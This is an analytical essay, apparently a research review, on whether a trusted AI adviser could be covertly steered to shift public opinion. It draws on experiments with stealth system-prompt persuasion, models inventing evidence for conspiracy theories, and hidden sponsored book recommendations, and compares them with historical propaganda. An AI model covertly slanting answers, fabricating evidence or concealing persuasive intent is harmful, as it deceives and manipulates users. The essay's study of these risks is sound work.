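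In one study, 39% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after one month. In another, about 14% remained after ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, 39% after one month would mean less than 0.01% (0.39¹⁰) after ten. Most of the fading therefore seems to happen early, and a small part of the effect lasts, though the two studies used different models and issues.

An adviser that people consult every week could repeat its case. Suppose it has one conversation a month that moves opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives each month. Opinion just after each conversation would eventually be about 16.7 points from where it began (10 + 4 + 1.6 + …). This is only arithmetic, because none of these experiments tested whether the effects of conversations add up this way. Hearing the same case again probably has less effect than hearing it the first time.

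### Truth and falsehood

If falsehoods were harder to argue for than truths, the public would have some protection against a controller who wanted them to believe something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether falsehoods are harder to argue for in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

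The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be chance. There was no control group, but earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted the theories just as readily and was about as persuasive. Participants also found the model more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, perhaps because they had heard less of the material before.

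The model was in some respects more persuasive when it argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In a later experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts. Those who had heard the case against a theory became much less willing to post in support of it, while those who had heard the case for it became only slightly more willing, if at all. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Such caution would make it harder for a controller to get users to spread a falsehood, but not to get them to believe it.

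Corrections worked very well. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told the participant that the AI had been deceiving them, and a second model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. But these corrections came within minutes, answered the exact claims the person had just heard, and disclosed the deception. Users of a steered adviser would be unlikely to get a correction with any of these features.

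In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, a little over a third of its previous effect, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model, looking for true things to say, ended up arguing against the theory. When it still argued in favour, it kept 64% of its effect, mostly by choosing true facts that supported the wrong conclusion. The adviser that mentions the incinerator's jobs but omits the air-quality study does something similar, and a fact-checker would find few false statements in either case.

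The fourth experiment compared four leading models from early 2026, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently train a model to resist whoever writes its instructions. That protects users from an operator who wants it to lie, but not from the developer, who could train the next version differently.

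People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, which fits the idea that reliance makes an adviser more influential. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so the people a steered adviser reaches most often may not be the easiest to influence.

### Signatures and donations

These results all concern what people told researchers they believed, except for the numbers of people who would share a post. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. An AI tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address,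 and clicked to sign.

The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI's instructions made less difference to signing than they had to opinions. In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies worked best, at 23.7 points. Getting people to make a concrete plan, or to agree to a series of small commitments, worked almost as well.

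The researchers found no correlation between how much a condition changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. But they had only 15 conditions to compare in the first experiment and eight in the second. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. These comparisons are too small to show that changing people's minds is unrelated to changing what they do, but results about opinions clearly can't substitute for results about behaviour.

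Who signed matters more for the argument about control. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, although opinions moved mainly among people who did not. So the AI was mostly getting people to act on views they already held. That could help win an election through turnout, but it is much weaker evidence that an adviser could get a population to do things it doesn't want to do.

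The contest with experts also tested behaviour with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Maier and colleagues had found that a trusted AI with no particular aim had little effect on donations, so Claude probably raised them because it was instructed to seek them.

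The mechanism is less clear here than for opinions. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, which is a kind of information. But in a questionnaire, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques, and the gap was largest for helping them plan how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 to divide, and neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

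Signing a petition and giving away part of a pound are both small commitments. Neither experiment tested a larger one, such as getting vaccinated or voting for a different candidate.

### Sponsored recommendations

People choosing a product often want a recommendation, so shopping is closer to trusted advice than a political argument is. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

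| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

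The detection score is an average across readers. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Arguing for the sponsored books changed readers' choices much more than listing them first, which made little difference. With the search page as the baseline, the third group's persuasion rate was (61.2 − 22.4) ÷ (100 − 22.4), so the chatbot persuaded half of the readers who would otherwise have picked something else. Few people have a firm view about a book they have never heard of, which presumably makes them easier to persuade about books than about politics. But voters may not have a firm view about a judicial race either, and they most often ask Claude for help deciding in low-profile contests.

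The warning and labels lowered the share of readers who picked a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. Readers may have been able to resist the persuasion but had little reason to avoid a sponsored book that sounded appealing. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. Labels might have more effect when the sponsored option is worse, like the flight that cost twice as much in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

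Readers could exchange their book for $1, and about the same share kept it in every group. After they learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by around five percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot had argued for the sponsored books. Some readers evidently minded having been steered, or trusted the recommendation less, but most who had wanted to keep their book still did.

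Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but cut the chatbot's lead over the search page by about half, from 38.8 points to 18.3. Only 14.6% of readers in the hidden-persuasion group reported any bias. A controller who had to stay hidden could also expect to lose some influence, although the remaining effect in this experiment was still large.

### Paid attention

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and those in the political experiments were paid. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments. Simon also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

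This is a serious problem for a campaign whose chatbot has to attract users. An AI adviser already has users, but they seldom ask about politics. A controller would have to wait for a relevant subject to come up and then insert the argument covertly, which may be far less effective. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for a single overt conversation.

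## How far covert steering works in everyday use

For a hidden slant to change someone's mind, the subject has to come up, the adviser has to use the opportunity to steer, and the user has to take in what it says. The user's view then has to change, and the change has to last. Most experiments pay people to have the conversations, which guarantees the early steps. Velez and colleagues mostly left those steps to everyday use, so their field experiment is the most direct test so far of the effect premise outside the laboratory.

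### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could import their preferences from it.

Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it. The researchers paid them for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups:

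- 1,422 people whose assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (the stealth group),
- 1,106 people whose assistant had no such instruction (the control group), and
- 632 people who used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, inside the final survey.

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to jobs, taxes, automation and household money, so an assistant could mention it without seeming odd. On the platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion, so an assistant would have had far fewer chances to bring up either of those topics.

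The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income wherever they fitted, at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The researchers compared the groups after eight weeks.

| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
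| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Velez and colleagues call the 0.034 estimate statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test in advance, which checks only for movement towards the side the assistant argued. The result is borderline by the more usual two-sided standard. The stealth persuasion may have had no effect, and a large effect is very unlikely, since even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the overt effect.

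In a separate trial, the two models that ran the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD respectively when they argued openly. The limited effect of covert steering was therefore not due to the models being unable to persuade.

### Where the effect disappears

The conversation logs show how little persuasion got through. These are averages for each person in the stealth group over the eight weeks:

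| Conversations | Number per person |
|---|---|
| All conversations | about 65 |
| With a possible opening for basic income, according to software | about 18 |
| In which the assistant mentioned it | about 2 |
| In which the assistant clearly argued the assigned side | 1.2 |

Conversations came close to basic income fairly often, but the assistant brought it up in only about one in nine of the 18 that the software counted as openings. Many of these were probably poor openings, since the software counted any conversation in which the user wrote something that might have led the assistant to mention basic income. Still, more chances to steer were lost at this step than at any other, and a controller can adjust it by writing a pushier instruction.

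The researchers had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. A company could make similar additions to its own product, but people would see them.

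An average over the whole stealth group includes many people whom the assistant never tried to persuade. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected nobody else, the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Velez and colleagues estimate the effect of stealth persuasion on people who were actually exposed to it at 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. That is only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Missing exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion, and the weaker effect on people who were exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

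Covert steering is weak partly because it uses few words. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI persuaded largely through the number of claims it made, and a passing remark has room for very few.

Timing may matter too. People in the overt group answered the survey questions straight after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have seen their last remark about basic income a month earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. With a one-week window, the estimate was 0.087 SD. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the results, and people who had recently talked about money may differ from those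 who hadn't. But the pattern is consistent with each remark having a small effect that wears off within days. Barnes's assistant bot keeps its influence because users come back before the effect of their last conversation has faded. With about one persuasive conversation every seven weeks, this assistant could not sustain its influence that way, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that its effect was building up.

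The experiment also found no sign that more exposure produced more persuasion. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict which participants would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's views moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that brief mentions are too weak for an extra one to matter. They may be right, but the experiment was too small to tell. The total effect works out at roughly 0.03 SD per persuasive conversation, and the top third had only about one more of these than the bottom third. Even if every conversation counted equally, the top third's views would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, a difference too small for the experiment to detect.

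### When the user raises the subject

The experiment on basic income tested one kind of steering, in which an adviser slips a subject into conversations about something else. The resident who asks about an incinerator has already raised the subject, so the adviser only has to slant its answer.

A pilot study on the same platform comes closer to that case. For nine days in July 2026, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave the assistant one of two hidden instructions that applied only when someone brought up social media. The assistant told some participants that social media is good for mental health, looked for sources that supported this view, and left out harms unless the user mentioned them. It gave the other participants a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the topic.

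The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth remarks. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for most of the next two months. Nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a belief about expert opinion lasted somewhat longer. Eight weeks on, people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

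Velez and colleagues did not preregister the pilot, and it concerned a different subject, so the comparison with basic income is rough. Still, the pilot casts some doubt on their conclusion that a company would have to persuade people overtly to achieve much, because the assistant had a moderate effect despite instructions never to disclose its lean. Whether the conversation is about the subject at all seems to matter more than whether the persuasion is open. Payment ensured that participants in the pilot discussed the subject, whereas ordinary users seldom raise politics.

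### What users noticed

Even one or two sentences at a time made some users suspicious. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to say it felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. These differences are small, but each is at least three times as large as the change in their views on basic income.

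The stealth group still sent about as many messages as the others and reported about as much trust in the assistant. Payment may explain the number of messages, because participants got $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Paying customers would have had less reason to stay. Participants had also agreed at the start to a study that might show them persuasive material, so they may have been more watchful than ordinary users.

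A more forceful controller would probably attract more suspicion. Participants rated the overt conversation 1.55 SD more likely to be an attempt to persuade them than a conversation about autumn. The researchers also took 437 messages that had opened stealth conversations, generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction, and scored the new and original replies with software trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Companies compete partly on how much people like the answers, so pushing harder would put a company at a disadvantage even if nobody worked out why its answers had got worse.

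### A more determined controller

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. People are unusually open to argument about basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas like it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. Participants were also paid to talk to the assistant at least ten times a week, and its home page nudged them towards economics.

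Other features of the experiment also limited the steering. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and changed only the system prompt. A developer could also use post-training to make the model more persuasive, or steer its choice of sources. Participants had only four weeks to come to trust the assistant. Those who trusted it most showed a larger effect (0.060 SD against 0.021), though the difference could easily be due to chance. A company could also favour a whole political outlook instead of one policy, which would give it chances to steer users in many more conversations but would also give auditors many more answers in which to find the slant.

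It is also unknown whether the effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect was so small.

On balance, the experiment is strong evidence against the specific fear that a company could quietly change public opinion by adding a line to a system prompt and letting its assistant drop hints. It is much weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions people ask, and it lasted weeks, not the years that Amodei's scenario covers.

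### Attention and the 2026 midterms

Simon and Tadepalli both argue that persuasive AI will disappoint anyone who tries to use it, because the hard part is getting people to listen. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest given that AI can write arguments almost for free, presumably because most of the remaining cost is getting people's attention.

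Campaigns' experience with AI texting points the same way. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a virtual assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters and offer to answer their questions. Just over 10,000, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A vendor interviewed in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* claimed that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But the same vendor had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, so the reply rate looks closer to 1% unless most people received several texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign with a 1.7% response rate, where 10% to 20% of those who responded, or about two or three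 of every thousand voters texted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democrat in West Virginia, "personally pretty against AI", who used the chatbots anyway to reach more voters than his volunteers could. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was on the other side. People using a steered adviser wouldn't know either, but those who have been getting useful answers from it for a year have less reason to wonder.

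Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). He reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead they lost badly, and by his account the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

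This inference is weak. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Voters whom the ads won over in September would already have shown up as Republicans in October's polls, so only a late swing could appear as a polling error, and polls go wrong for many other reasons. The same reasoning would also show that AI persuasion works, because Chris Taylor had an AI campaigning for her and won easily, yet 10,000 replies can't explain a lopsided statewide result.

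More importantly, an AI-generated ad is still an ad. The viewer could not ask it a question, had no history with it, and knew that a campaign wanted their vote. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) compiled its list by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals and deepfakes, so "AI" describes how someone made the pictures. Political ads had small effects before AI, and there was little reason to expect cheaper pictures to change that. Neither party ran a widely used assistant, so the midterms did not test what would happen if one did.

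Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. He writes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and that many had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. The report dates from 2024, but a better model would not obviously fix the lack of real readers it describes.

He carefully limits his claim, setting aside cases such as an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations. Within that scope, the argument about attention is convincing. Outsiders who use AI to write to strangers have mostly failed to get their attention. An established adviser already has its users' attention, at least on the questions they bring, so this evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the influence of propagandists without an audience than the influence of whoever runs the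 assistant. The experiment on basic income is a better guide to the assistant's case, and there attention explained only part of the shortfall.

### Writing assistants

A tool that helps people write offers a few words while the user is deciding what to say. It does not need to hold the user's attention for long, or to bring up a subject, because the user has already chosen one.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested covert steering with GPT-3-era models. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant had carried over into the posts. It also affected the writers' own answers in a later survey, although nobody had argued with them.

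Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in March 2026, using slanted autocomplete suggestions on questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the second, the researchers asked participants for their views beforehand, and the control group's views did not shift. People who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and Scientific American reports that this included people who used none of the suggested text. Few noticed the bias, and warning people about it did not protect them.

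A suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ideas the AI presents. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence against the death penalty has still thought about its argument, perhaps instead of recalling one of their own. If this explanation is right, asking people to review AI suggestions critically would not fully protect them, because the AI's slant has already determined which ideas they are reviewing.

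The researchers chose the topic in these experiments, as they did in the ones on conversation. This is a weakness because few people sit down on an ordinary day to write about felons' voting rights, so a writing assistant slanted only on that question would have as few chances to steer people as a chatbot. It would have more if it were slanted on subjects that people write about at work, such as an incinerator in a planning officer's report or a new exam in a teacher's letter. It would also be on hand whenever they wrote, whereas the assistant in the eight-week experiment worked its argument into about one in 50 conversations.

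Slanted writing also reaches people who never use the tool. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, and studies how this changes readers' perceptions of the writers and their opinions. A council that reads a hundred letters drafted with the same assistant could get a wrong idea of what residents think, even if no resident's view had changed.

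### Advice about money

Practical advice can change what people do without involving their politics. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending.

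The study did not test steering, and the AI's advice to economise may have been sensible. But budget advice avoids the obstacle that made the stealth assistant fail, because people ask about their budgets without prompting. The advice also left respondents' understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. An experiment that measured only beliefs, as most research on AI persuasion does, would therefore have found very little effect.

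## What propaganda and broadcasting achieved

The longest experiment on a steered AI adviser lasted eight weeks. Governments, preachers and television networks have spoken to millions of people for years, so their record gives a rough idea of how much power a trusted channel brings.

### From all-powerful propaganda to personal influence

After the First World War, several prominent writers credited propaganda with enormous power. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), called it one of the most powerful instruments of the modern world. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, wrote in *Propaganda* (1928) that the people who shape opinion out of sight are "an invisible government which is the true ruling power of our country". The argument about AI advisers reaches roughly the same conclusion about a different technology.

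Bernays approved of propaganda. According to *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of research on voters, consumers, donors and investors, he thought that even distorted messages often inform people. The journalist Walter Lippmann was more pessimistic. Citizens in a democracy have to give opinions on matters they cannot observe, and he feared that those in power would supply those opinions.

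None of these writers had measured how many minds propaganda changed. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed a group of voters through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that months of speeches and broadcasts mostly left people surer of what they already thought. Very few switched parties, and people with more exposure to the campaign were, if anything, less likely to switch. For decades afterwards, most researchers believed that the media had "minimal effects".

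Lazarsfeld's voters mentioned conversations about the election more often than anything they had read or heard on the radio. He and Elihu Katz followed this up in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about how they had made up their minds on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that media influence travels in two steps, first to "opinion leaders", the people in any social circle who follow a subject closely, and then from them to acquaintances who trust them. An opinion leader can also soften the message, dispute it or fail to pass it on.

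An AI adviser can perform both steps. It reads the news and explains it to the user, so the neighbour who might have said "I wouldn't believe that" may never get the chance. It also has several of the advantages that Lazarsfeld's team saw in conversation over broadcasting. People are less on guard in casual talk, their objections can be answered immediately, and they trust the person they are talking to. But the team also thought that people go along with friends to stay on good terms with them, and few users would worry about offending a chatbot. People will also keep discussing what their advisers tell them with one another, so opinion leaders will keep some of their influence.

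Experiments on voter turnout show that personal contact can make a message much more persuasive. In New Haven in 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to some households and printed cards with the same content to others. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's calculation, the canvassers persuaded 15.6% of the people they reached who would not otherwise have voted, and the cards persuaded 1.0%. In other experiments, personal phone calls worked well, while calls from marketing firms had much less effect. It is hard to say which of these a chatbot resembles. A text from a campaign's bot is probably more like the card, while an assistant that someone has used for a year may be closer to the canvasser.

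### The persuasion rate

Researchers calculate these percentages with a formula that DellaVigna and Gentzkow apply throughout their survey:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent.
- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do what the message asks, such as voting.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups who actually receive the message.
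- y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all. When researchers can't observe this, they use yC.

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a campaign's mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group receive one, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01/0.1 × 1/0.2, or 50%. Dividing by 0.1 adjusts for people the mailers never reached, and dividing by 0.2 leaves out those who needed no persuading.

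A message can persuade half of the people open to persuasion and still barely change the result if it reaches few people. If everyone had received a mailer and the persuasion rate had stayed the same, turnout would have risen by ten points. A high persuasion rate therefore matters much more for a channel that already reaches most of the population.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the formula often overstates the share of people whom a message persuaded. The formula also requires an estimate of how many people were listening, which can involve a lot of guesswork for old broadcasts.

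### Natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign towns to a dictator's radio station, so they compare how people voted in places where reception differed for reasons that had little to do with politics, such as a hill blocking a transmitter or a cable company's choice of channels. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) did this for German radio in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. Wang (2021) did it in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* for Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with an enormous radio audience in 1930s America. The other figures below come from DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey.

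| Channel and election | Message | Effect on the vote | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, September 1930 | Against the Nazis and other extremists | Nazis 4.1 points lower than without radio | 36.8% |
| German radio, March 1933 | For the Nazis | Nazis 2.9 points higher than without radio | 9.8% |
| Father Coughlin, US, 1936 | Against Roosevelt | Roosevelt 2.4 points lower for each SD of signal strength | 28% |
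| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Against the government party | Opposition 2.2 points higher where people could get NTV | 10.2% |
| Fox News, US, 2000 | For Republicans | Republicans 0.4 points higher in towns with the channel | 11.6% |
| *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Leaning Democratic | Democrats 11.2 points higher among people sent the paper | 20% |

The effects on the vote differ widely, mainly because exposure varied. The *Washington Post* figure comes from an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen people a subscription to the paper, while only some people in towns with Fox News watched the channel.

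German radio carried almost no politics until 1929. That year, nationalist parties including the Nazis forced a referendum on war reparations, and the government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches in its own favour. It kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never had access to radio before, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

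Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts. Where reception was good, the Nazi vote grew more slowly between 1928 and 1930 but faster between November 1932 and March 1933. This reversal is good evidence that the content of the broadcasts made the difference, rather than something else about places with good reception. The persuasion rates are less certain because they are based on the assumption that four voters listened to each subscribed set.

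The German case is much weaker as evidence of control. The Weimar government had a monopoly on radio and kept the Nazis off it, yet their vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Germany was in a depression, and people could still read Nazi newspapers and attend rallies. Hitler gained control of radio because he was already chancellor. By the March 1933 election, his government had arrested the Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties, so radio added a few points to a campaign that also used a great deal of force.

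Father Coughlin had about 30 million weekly listeners in the mid-1930s. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said that people trusted Coughlin partly because he was a religious authority. Coughlin had also supported Roosevelt at first. In his 1933 broadcasts, about two-thirds of his references to Roosevelt were positive and none were negative. By 1936, almost 80% were negative.

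Coughlin's broadcasts are probably the closest historical parallel to a controller taking over an established adviser. He won his listeners' trust, then turned them against the president they had voted for. The main difference is that Coughlin changed his mind in public, and his listeners knew whose opinion they were hearing.

Wang estimates that Coughlin's broadcasts persuaded 28% of regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points and raised regular listening by about 12.1 points. Without the broadcasts, Roosevelt would have won an estimated 70.7% of the vote in the counties studied, so the persuasion rate is 2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707), or 28%. The listening figure relies on a 1938 poll that asked people to remember what they had listened to before the 1936 election, and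 statistical error alone gives the persuasion rate a range of about 11% to 46%.

Even on these figures, Coughlin did not come close to deciding the election, since Roosevelt carried all but two states. William Lemke, the candidate of the party Coughlin had helped to found, won about 2% of the vote.

The effect lasted longer than those in the AI experiments. Counties with a stronger signal were still less favourable to Roosevelt in 1944, four years after Coughlin had left the air, whereas most of the effect of one AI conversation had disappeared after ten months. Years of weekly broadcasts may have had a more lasting influence than a single conversation, or neighbours who had all listened may have reinforced one another's opinions.

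Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared 9,256 American towns, only some of which had Fox News on cable by 2000. They found that the channel had a similar effect on the presidential race and on Senate races it didn't cover, so viewers seem to have changed their view of the Republican Party and not only of its presidential candidate. Channels with low numbers get more viewers, and Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used this in *Bias in Cable News* (2017) to measure the network's influence. They estimated that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of its channel number. A later study, described in PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, also used channel positions and concluded that the network's influence had grown.

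In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, every major television network except NTV supported the government party, and only parts of the country could receive NTV. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that NTV won votes for the opposition at the modest rate in the table. Adena and colleagues cite 65% from the same research, but for a different outcome, the share of viewers NTV persuaded *not* to vote for the government party.

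The other cases fit this pattern. The two highest rates in the table are for broadcasts against someone, and the broadcasts supporting the Nazis and the Republicans did less well. As Adena and colleagues point out, a voter who turns against a party can support any of its rivals or stay at home, while a voter who turns towards it can show this only by voting for it. Someone who controlled a trusted channel might therefore find it easier to ruin a reputation than to make people want a particular ruler, but control, in the sense of choosing what people believe, requires the second.

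### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

Hutu extremists founded the Rwandan radio station RTLM in 1993. It was the country's most popular station in 1994, when its broadcasters urged listeners to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in about three months.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not others, so the paper compared how many people the authorities later prosecuted in each. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised participation in the violence by 12% to 13%. The paper attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station. Coverage by Radio Rwanda, which did not broadcast such calls to kill, had no comparable effect.

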